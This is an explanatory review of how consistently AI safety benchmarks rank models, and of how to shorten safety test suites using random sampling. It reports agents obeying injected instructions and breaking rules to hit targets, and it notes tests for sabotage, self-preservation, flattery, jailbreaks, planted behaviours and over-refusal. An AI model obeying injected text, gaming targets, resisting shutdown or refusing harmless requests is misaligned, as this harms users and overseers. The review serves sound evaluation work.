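*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. Li and colleagues ran the first three themselves, using 50 cases per model for AgentHarm and InjecAgent and up to 250 for AgentDojo. For ODCV-Bench, they used scores its developers had released.

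They measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which summarizes any number of rankings in one figure between 0 and 1. If m benchmarks each rank n models, the first step is to add up each model's ranks. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Suppose four benchmarks rank three models. If all four agree, the models' rank totals are 4, 8 and 12, S is 32 and W is 1. If two benchmarks give one order and the other two give the reverse, every total is 8 and W is 0. Random rankings rarely cancel out exactly, and their W averages 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks.

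For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). This is lower than the average expected by chance, and about 94% of random sets of rankings would agree at least this well. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of benchmarks, calculated from W as (mW − 1)/(m − 1), was −0.20.

The scores of individual models show how sharply the benchmarks disagree. Higher numbers are less safe:

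| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

The W of 0.10 is uncertain, partly because it depends on how the calculation treats ties. Ten of the 11 models scored 0.00 on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. With the standard correction for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, still below the chance average. Many AgentHarm scores are also too close to separate with 50 tasks. For example, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 0.04 is 0.01 to 0.13, which overlaps the interval of 0.06 to 0.24 for a score of 0.12.

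The AgentDojo scores are the most puzzling. Three leading models obeyed hidden instructions in nearly every case on AgentDojo and in none of the 50 cases on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test the same weakness. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result genuine, partly because four of its simulated settings, such as banking and travel, rank the models similarly. But a scoring mistake that reversed the results would produce the same consistency. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but reversing the AgentDojo scores would raise W to about 0.56, well above chance. The study's main conclusion therefore depends heavily on one benchmark.

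#### A correlation that disappeared

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated the comparison with more models, up to 22 from 2024 and 2025. They used AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge, in which a model reads records of other agents' actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, which left three benchmarks to compare:

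| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 |

The paper reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, but this seems to include two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. The median for the three pairs of safety benchmarks is only 0.02.

Early in the project, with seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64. Models that were good at recognizing safe behaviour seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate that strongly about as often.

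Even 18 models may be too few. Leaving out all the models from a single developer gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. A table of six or seven models is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks agree or conflict.

### How much an average score depends on the tests

Companies sometimes combine several benchmarks into one safety score. If the benchmarks disagree, the score may depend more on which ones the company chose than on the model. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1960s for tests of people, provides a way to measure how much the choice of benchmarks affects the score.

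*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of users and needless refusal. Each model answered the questions directly and through three *scaffolds*, software that organizes a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. The main study contains 60,112 scored responses.

The *generalizability coefficient*, G, is the share of the variation in models' average scores that would persist if the evaluator had chosen other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. With four of each,

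G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(rest)/16]

V(model) is the variance in safety between models. V(model × benchmark) is large if some models do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and V(model × scaffold) is the equivalent for scaffolds. The last term covers everything else. A G of 1 would mean the choice of tests made no difference to how the models compare, and a G near 0 would mean the averages reveal almost nothing lasting about the models.

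Gringras found a G of 0.251. V(model) was about 0.00069, so lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Together, these values imply that the choice of tests added an error of about 4.5 points to each average, so a model with a three-point lead could easily lose it under a different set of benchmarks.

Most of the instability came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, which accounted for 58.8% of the total variance in the analysis. Adding tests would raise G slowly. Gringras projects that it would reach only 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

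These estimates are very uncertain because only five models had complete results. The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be anything from useless to very good. Leaving out the flattery benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, while analyzing the data before exclusions gave 0.00. Gringras concludes that a single combined score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. That seems right, but the study hasn't shown that such scores are worthless.

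### Different dangers or poor measurement

A low correlation between benchmarks is not enough to tell whether they test separate weaknesses or test the same weakness badly. An evaluator needs all of them in the first case, but in the second, running more of them mostly adds noise.

#### Evidence that the suites test different things

Safety benchmarks differ in subject. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared the prompts in five of them. They converted each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, compressed these to two dimensions and used an algorithm to group similar prompts. They found six groups, on subjects such as self-harm, weapons and privacy. The GretelAI benchmark concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix put more emphasis on self-harm.

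Bennion and colleagues measured how distinct the groups were with the *silhouette score*. For each prompt, a is its average distance from the other prompts in its group, and b is its average distance from the prompts in the nearest other group. The prompt's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the overall score is the average across all prompts. It can range from −1 to 1. They got 0.470, so the groups are fairly distinct but not cleanly separated.

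But this score measures separation between subjects, not between benchmarks. Two benchmarks that each covered all six subjects equally could produce the same score. Bennion and colleagues also chose their settings to make the score high. They did not run the prompts on any model, and prompts on different subjects can expose the same behaviour, such as obeying anyone who claims to be a doctor.

Better evidence comes from each benchmark's internal consistency. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's questions into two halves and compared the models' scores on them. After a standard adjustment for the halves' shorter length, the correlations for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm were all at least 0.96. Each benchmark therefore ranks models consistently, so a shortage of questions cannot explain why the benchmarks' results differ from one another.

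AgentHarm also agreed with another test of willingness to help with harm. Wang and colleagues gave the models harmful requests inside three *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation with AgentHarm was +0.72 across 19 models, although the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). When two tests of the same thing agree, disagreement between tests of different things is probably real.

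#### Evidence of poor measurement

A benchmark can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labelled every record as unsafe would score

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models scored less than this, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

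A different weakness of InjecAgent is that its scorer often cannot read some models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave only 116 readable answers to 300 questions. It resisted the attack in 32% of the readable answers, but its score would be 12% if every unreadable answer counted as a failure and 74% if every one counted as safe.

The form of a question can affect a model's safety score as much as its content. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, measured safety was about 5 points higher on the bias benchmark and about 20 points higher on the flattery benchmark. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so these differences reflect both format and scoring.

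#### Separating the two explanations

Psychologists have had a way to address this problem since 1959. They compare the correlation between tests of the same trait that use different methods with the correlation between tests of different traits that use the same method. If the tests work, the first correlation should be higher.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this method to their five benchmarks and 13 models, treating each kind of harm as a trait and each benchmark as a method. These are some of the average correlations between model rankings:

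| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A model's privacy rank in one benchmark predicts its rank on other harms in that benchmark much better than it predicts its privacy rank in other benchmarks, so two tests labeled "privacy" may not be interchangeable. The benchmarks agree well on fraud, but a model's fraud rank predicts its rank on other harms in the same benchmark about equally well, so the rankings hardly distinguish fraud from other harms. Two of the models altered to remove refusals ranked near the bottom under every combination of prompts and scorer compared, which probably raised many of the correlations.

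Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a similar approach on a much larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one was supposed to measure. The rankings agreed consistently within groups such as reasoning or knowledge, but correlations were often close to zero or negative within refusal, bias and unsafe content detection.

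A question in BBQ, a popular bias test, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

They also found that benchmarks with the same score format tended to agree, sometimes more than benchmarks with the same purpose. In a regression on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared purpose. This result is hard to interpret because judge models score many of the refusal benchmarks, so format and purpose partly coincide. Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of bad design, since a concept such as bias may cover several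 unrelated tendencies.

Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on benchmarks for *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests. Researchers created the over-refusal benchmarks to catch this problem, so an evaluator who dropped them because they conflicted with other benchmarks would lose evidence of it.

Each explanation therefore seems to be right for some pairs of suites. To tell which applies to a given pair, researchers would need results from many models on at least two suites for each kind of harm, with several scorers grading every response. If two privacy suites agreed once they shared a scorer, their earlier disagreement came from the scoring. If they still disagreed, researchers would have to read the prompts to see whether they test different aspects of privacy. Even suites that agree could be wrong in the same way, so researchers would also need an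 outside check, such as whether the models that fail these suites leak private data in realistic use.

Benchmarks would probably still disagree somewhat even if they shared a method. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Zaman and colleagues that tested how often six models manipulate people in six environments, all built within one framework. The average correlation between environments was 0.055. Six models is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a model's behavior in one situation may be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

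### Several tests of one model

No published study appears to report how much two safety suites, or two orderings of one suite, overlap in the failures they find in the same model by a given point, such as after the first 10% of tests. The closest evidence comes from cases where the same system was tested by several evaluators, or with several tools or attacks.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published their findings at the same time. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the tests used simulated scenarios to look for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. VentureBeat reports that both companies found that reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat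 models such as GPT-4.1.

So o4-mini is among the weaker models in one account and among the stronger in the other. Both can be true, since a model may resist tricks and still agree to a plain harmful request. But both accounts compare whole models, and to measure overlap the companies would have to match individual failures in the same model.

Models with planted behaviours allow a more exact comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues built an AI agent that investigates their 56 altered models, and compared its success rates with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent.

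Success rates don't determine overlap, though. If two sets of tools each exposed the behaviour in 30 of the 56 models, they could have anywhere from four to 30 of those models in common, an overlap of 7% to 100%. Since the researchers released the models and the agent, someone could run the agent with each set of tools and count the models in which both expose the behaviour.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) comes closer to measuring overlap within a single model. It tested four models on tasks they normally got right, adding two kinds of misleading text, which it calls conclusion poison and evidence poison. In every model, each kind caused some failures that the other did not, so an evaluator who used only one would have missed some failures. Jev 1.13 normally got 1,365 tasks right but answered only 13% of them correctly under both kinds of attack.

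The most detailed figures come from software security. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) used language models to scan programs for flaws and grouped the results by root cause, so several reports of one flaw counted once. Each of 24 configurations ran twice, and the overlap between the two runs ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model. A single run therefore found, on average, about 68% to 91% of what the two runs found together.

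Across all the models, the scans found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs. Only 38 flaws (14%) were each found by only one model, but no model found nearly all 265. These were complete scans, and the overlaps could have been quite different if each scan had stopped after its first tenth.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares failures across models rather than across benchmarks. It divides the range of possible behaviour into a grid and records the cells in which each of five models fails. The overlap between pairs of models was 0.48 to 0.69. This gives some support to ranking prompts by how earlier models failed, because different models share many weaknesses. The result does not show whether a second suite would have found the same weaknesses in any one model.

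## Checking a shortened suite before relying on it

Evaluators who want to run only the top tenth of a suite usually have evidence that the ordering worked on planted faults or on an earlier model. Software researchers have studied how well such evidence predicts an ordering's performance on real faults and later versions, with mixed results. Evaluators can also check the new model directly by running a random sample of the prompts they left out.

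### From planted faults to real ones

Researchers often score orderings on mutants because real faults are hard to collect. To see whether this matters, Luo and colleagues ran eight techniques on 357 real faults from five Java programs. They then scored the same techniques on equally large sets of mutants from those programs, drawing 100 sets for each program. They also repeated the comparison without mutants that were trivially easy to detect or that other mutants made redundant. These are the average APFD scores:

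| Technique | Real faults | All mutants | Without easy or redundant mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of topics | 0.700 | 0.832 | 0.612 |
| Diversity of wording | 0.696 | 0.834 | 0.620 |
| Adaptive random | 0.657 | 0.800 | 0.622 |
| Total greedy on lines executed | 0.610 | 0.757 | 0.534 |
| Search-based | 0.600 | 0.784 | 0.578 |
| Additional greedy on functions called | 0.597 | 0.818 | 0.612 |
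| Total greedy on functions called | 0.594 | 0.743 | 0.561 |
| Additional greedy on lines executed | 0.583 | 0.897 | 0.664 |

Scores averaged about 0.18 higher on the full set of mutants than on real faults. Removing the easy and redundant mutants closed most of that gap, but the techniques still ranked differently on mutants and real faults. Additional greedy on lines executed ranked first on both sets of mutants and last on real faults. In 16 of the 28 pairs of techniques, the same technique scored higher on real faults and on the full set of mutants, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

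The differences between the techniques' APFD scores on real faults were not statistically significant, so additional greedy may not be the worst of the eight, but it lost the clear lead it had on mutants. The rankings on mutants and real faults agreed better under APFDc, which accounts for running time (a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.14 for APFD), probably because a test takes about as long to run whichever faults the researchers count.

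Agreement also depended on the program. It was strong for Closure, a compiler whose developers often fix faults by changing a condition, which is also what many planted faults do. It was weak or negative for Lang, where fixes more often involve larger changes, such as new error-handling code. Planted faults seem to be a better guide when they resemble the mistakes that the program's developers make.

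Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018), in *Using Controlled Numbers of Real Faults and Mutants*, reached a similar conclusion with 125 faults from the same collection, so the two studies are not fully independent. They controlled how many faults each program contained, because the score for a single fault depends heavily on luck. With one fault per program, real faults took longer to find than mutants on all four programs where they could compare the two. On Math, one of the four, it took an average of 1,462 tests to reach a real fault and 816 to reach a mutant. Across the four programs, the extra tests amounted to between 11% and 18% of the suite.

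The orderings also lost most of their advantage over chance on real faults. Additional greedy had a 66–80% probability of scoring higher than a random order on single mutants, but 37–58% on single real faults. With ten faults in Lang, the probability was 96% for mutants and 36% for real faults, so a random order would usually have been better on the real faults. There were exceptions, such as total greedy, which had a probability of more than 70% with ten real faults in Math or Time.

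Paterson and colleagues found a likely reason. On average, about three tests revealed each real fault, and about 57 revealed each mutant. In a random order of 2,000 tests, the first of three tests that reveal a fault comes at about position 500 on average, and the first of 57 at about position 35.

An evaluator who tests an ordering on models with planted behaviours should therefore count how many prompts reveal each behaviour. If 200 prompts in a suite of 5,000 reveal a behaviour, a random tenth of the suite will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only three do, the chance is 27%. An ordering's success at finding behaviours that many prompts reveal is therefore weak evidence that it will find those that only a few reveal.

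### From one version to the next

Orderings look more reliable when the faults stay similar and only the program's version changes. In their 2018 study of 58 programs, Luo and colleagues chose 12 with 66 versions in total, ordered the tests using information from an older version, and scored the ordering on mutants of the newest one. Orderings based on old versions did about as well as those based on recent ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that changes to a program rarely alter how its tests compare with one another, so that, for example, a test that covers more code than most will probably continue to do so.

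However, they ignored any test developers had added since the older version. In *How Does Regression Test Prioritization Perform in Real-World Software Evolution?*, Lu, Lou and colleagues ran the experiment on eight Java projects, both with and without new tests. The age of the coverage data made little difference when they included only tests that existed in every version, but old data did much worse when they included new tests. On java-apns, additional greedy had a median APFD of 0.59 with coverage data from the oldest version and 0.87 with current data. On la4j, the oldest data gave about 0.71 with new tests and 0.93 without them. In several cases, the orderings were no better than random once the suite had grown.

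Part of this loss probably comes from the new tests, which Lu and colleagues placed alphabetically at the end of the ordering because they had no coverage data. A ranking based on past failures would also put new prompts near the end, since they have no recorded failures. This would be a bad default for a safety suite, because evaluators often write new prompts in response to a new attack or a new ability. It would be safer to run all the new prompts until they have a history of their own.

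The ranking of old prompts could also change when the model changes. Two versions of a program a few dozen commits apart share most of their code. A small update to an AI model may be comparable, but a new model can differ from its predecessor in almost every response. Both software studies ordered tests by coverage, text or call graphs, so the stability of those orderings is not evidence that a ranking based on past failures would be equally stable, especially if developers have since fixed those failures.

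### Companies that rely on a subset

The strongest case for running only some tests comes from predictive test selection, which uses machine learning to estimate which tests a code change will break. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a system the company had used for more than a year. For each change, the system first lists the tests that depend on the changed files, directly or indirectly. For the company's mobile apps, the list could include up to a quarter of all tests. Boosted decision trees, trained on past changes and their test results, then estimate each test's chance of failing. The system runs only the tests most likely to fail, about a third of those listed.

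Running only selected tests doubled the efficiency of Facebook's testing infrastructure and still caught more than 99.9% of faulty changes before other engineers could see them. A faulty change counts as caught if at least one of the selected tests fails. The system was required to catch only 95% of individual test failures, because one failure is enough to stop a change and the engineer can then investigate the rest.

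Several conditions made this possible. Facebook had a large record of past changes and test results. It could regularly retrain the system on recent changes and check its accuracy on others. When collecting training data, it reran failed tests many times to separate real regressions from *flaky* failures, where a test gives different results on the same code. It also tested every change exhaustively before releasing it to users, so a later check could still catch a regression that the subset missed.

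Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, measured how much the failure history contributes. They used three large projects: autonomous driving software at BMW, a code analysis product called Teamscale, and GitLab, a platform for software development. They trained their models on the earliest 80% of test runs and scored them on later ones, as a company would have to do in practice. One of their models used no test results at all. It learned from which tests developers had edited at the same time as which code. These are the APFD scores:

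| How they ranked the tests | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Same, without each test's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Trained on which tests and code changed together | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Recently failed tests first | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Failure history helped, but 39% of the tests that failed in the final runs had no earlier failure on record. Running recently failed tests first did much worse than the trained rankings on BMW's software. Jungwirth and colleagues also warn that failure rates favour tests that fail repeatedly, which can make a ranking look better than it is.

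Flaky failures can also damage the history. In JabRef, an open-source program for managing references, more than 90% of 1,065 test failures over 50 months were flaky. When Jungwirth and colleagues reversed 10% of the training labels, the rankings trained on past failures became significantly worse on all three projects.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

An AI developer can meet some of these conditions by saving every result, repeating prompts that fail and updating the ranking after each test run. Getting enough full runs is the hardest condition to meet. GitLab's data included about 10,000 test runs in 60 days, while a developer that releases six models a year and runs the whole suite on each gets only six sets of results a year. It could add versions saved during training, but these may be too similar to provide much new information.

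Safety suites also have no equivalent of the dependency list. Facebook's system first excluded most of the tests because the code change could not affect them, then chose a third of the rest. Nobody can yet rule out most of a safety suite this way after a model is retrained.

Some software-testing shortcuts would carry the same risk. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* describes FastLane, which groups tests that often fail together and runs only one from each group. An evaluator could do this with prompts, but retraining might fix the model's response to the prompt chosen from a group and leave the others failing.

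The goal also differs. Finding at least one failure is useful when most code changes have none. But almost every AI model will fail some prompts in a large suite, so an evaluator learns little from a subset that reveals one failure. And if the shortened suite is the last check before release, no later check will catch the failures it misses.

Predictive selection therefore seems most promising for a developer that tests many small updates to one model and still runs the full suite regularly. An outside evaluator with two weeks of access to a new model has almost none of the conditions that made the method work at Facebook.

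Evaluators can test an ordering on past results before using it. They should leave out the most recent model, build the ordering from the older models' results, and calculate what share of the most recent model's failures the first tenth of the tests would have found. Leaving out a random model would be a weaker check, because the ordering could then use results from newer models, which wouldn't be available in real use.

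### Sampling what the ordering left out

Running a random sample of the omitted prompts on the new model can show what an ordering misses there, which past results cannot. Unlike capture-recapture, this method does not depend on two searches being independent.

Suppose a suite has 5,000 prompts, and the top 500 reveal 60 failures. The evaluator then runs 300 prompts chosen at random from the other 4,500. If none fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the omitted prompts, or about 45, would fail. At a higher failure rate, a sample of 300 would have no failures less than 5% of the time. For any sample without failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts in the sample.

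A clean sample does not prove that recall is high. If the ordering found 60 failures and missed 45, its recall was only 57%. If it had found five and missed 45, its recall would have been 10%. The sample limits how many failures the evaluator has missed, and recall also depends on how many the top 500 revealed. This table shows what samples of different sizes would establish if none of the sampled prompts failed:

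| Omitted prompts sampled | Most failing prompts likely to be missed | Lowest likely recall of the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 133 | 31% |
| 300 | 45 | 57% |
| 900 | 15 | 80% |
| 1,500 | 9 | 87% |

The limits are slightly too pessimistic for the larger samples, because these include a substantial share of the omitted prompts. Even after correcting for this, the evaluator would have to run about 1,600 omitted prompts with no failures to show that recall was at least 90%. Together with the top 500, that is 42% of the suite. Showing that a shortened suite finds nearly all failures can therefore require running many of the prompts the evaluator hoped to skip.

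#### When the sample contains failures

Suppose instead that six of the 300 sampled prompts fail. That 2% rate implies about 90 failing prompts among the 4,500. The full suite would then contain about 150 failing prompts, and the top 500 would include 60 of them, a recall of 40%.

This estimate is rough. With six failures in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which corresponds to about 33 to 194 failing prompts. Recall could therefore be from 24% to 65%. This range is still narrow enough to reject a claim that the top tenth finds 90% of failures.

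Each failure in the sample represents 15 omitted prompts, so mistakes by the scorer matter a lot. If two of the six failures turn out to be false alarms, the estimate falls from 90 missed failures to 60 and recall rises from 40% to 50%. Checking six responses by hand takes very little time. (For a fair comparison, the evaluator should check the 60 failures in the top 500 as well.)

Missed failures are harder to notice because finding them means reading responses the scorer marked as passing. If the scorer catches only 76% of failures, as the judge model did in Broadwater and Broadwater's study, a sample with no recorded failures would be consistent with up to about 59 failing prompts instead of 45.

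The evaluator should also take as many responses per prompt in the sample as in the top 500. If the evaluator takes 20 responses to each prompt in the top 500 but only one to each in the sample, they will miss many prompts in the sample that fail only occasionally, and so overestimate recall.

#### Small categories

A result for the whole suite is weak evidence about any one part of it. If the omitted prompts are split evenly between ten categories of harm, a sample of 300 will include about 30 from each. Even with no failures among those 30, the category's failure rate could be almost 10%, or about 43 of its 450 omitted prompts. If only one omitted prompt reveals a rare behaviour, the sample has a one-in-15 chance of including it.

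### A procedure for a limited budget

Before shortening a run, an evaluator can decide how many failures of each severity would be acceptable to miss. That number may be zero for the most severe failures, such as giving working instructions for a weapon. In that case, the evaluator should run every prompt that could reveal such a failure, and sample enough responses to each to catch failures that occur only some of the time.

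For less severe failures, the acceptable miss rate determines the size of the random sample. A limit of 1% requires about 300 random prompts with no failures, and 0.5% requires about 600. The rest of the budget can go to the top-ranked prompts. This is safer than running the ranked prompts first and sampling with what is left, because the ranked prompts reveal failures to fix but can't be used to estimate how many others remain.

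Here is one way to spend a budget of 1,000 prompts on a suite of 5,000:

| Severity of possible failures | Prompts in suite | Run from the top of the ranking | Run at random from the rest | Most failing prompts likely to be missed, if none in the sample fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 200 (all) | None left | None left out |
| Moderate | 1,800 | 180 | 300 | 16 |
| Mild | 3,000 | 200 | 120 | 69 |

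The evaluator should write down the limits and choose the random sample before seeing any results. Otherwise, after a failure, the evaluator may be tempted to draw another sample and report only the clean one. If one of the first 300 prompts fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1% to 1.6%. Running 300 more is reasonable, but the evaluator has to count all 600 prompts, including the one that failed.

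If the number of missed failures could exceed the limit, the evaluator can look for something the failures in the sample have in common, such as a language or a file format, then run all the omitted prompts that share it and sample again from the rest. If the failures have nothing obvious in common, the ranking gives little guidance, and the safest response is to run the full suite for that level of severity.

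#### Saving time on agent tasks

If the evaluator runs all the chosen tests, their order affects how long the run takes but not what it finds. Agent tasks can need elaborate environments, and a random sample may be scattered across many of them, so switching between environments can add time. Wang, Yi and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Hierarchy-Aware Regression Test Prioritization*, for software whose modules need different test setups. In 43 test runs from 28 projects, ordinary orderings switched between modules an average of 33.6 times, compared with 5.8 for orderings that kept each module's tests together. The evaluator can likewise group the chosen tasks by environment without changing the sample.

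#### After each new model

The evaluator should rebuild the ranking from the newest results whenever the model changes. If a team only ever runs the top of its ranking, it gets no new results for the prompts at the bottom, so they stay there even if the updated model would fail them. The random sample prevents this by collecting results from across the whole suite. Occasional full runs do so more thoroughly, and a developer could schedule one for each major model and use shortened runs for the updates in between.

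Each new model also needs a fresh random sample. Once developers have seen which sampled prompts failed and trained the model to handle them, those prompts no longer represent the ones nobody ran.

### Signs that an ordering has stopped working

The clearest sign that a ranking isn't helping is a random sample that fails almost as often as the top of the ranking. In the example with 60 failures in the top 500 and six in the sample of 300, the failure rates are 12% and 2%. The rate for the whole suite would be about 3%, so the ranking finds failures about four times as fast as random order would. If both rates were near 5%, the ranking would be no better than random order.

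A sudden drop in failures among the top-ranked prompts can also mean that the shortened suite now misses most failures. Suppose the next model fails only 10 of the top 500 prompts, but the random sample still has a failure rate of 2%. About 90 failures then lie outside the top 500, which has a recall of about 10%. The developer has probably fixed only the prompts it knew about.

If the last 100 of the top 500 prompts reveal nearly as many failures as the first 100, there are probably many more failures just below the cutoff. In that case, the evaluator should continue down the list until failures become rare.

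The model may fail on new prompts much more often than on old ones, which suggests that the older part of the suite no longer covers the model's main weaknesses. The random sample may also reveal a kind of failure that never appeared in the top 500. Even one such failure is reason to look further if it is mild. If it is severe, the evaluator should run every remaining prompt in that category before deciding about the model.
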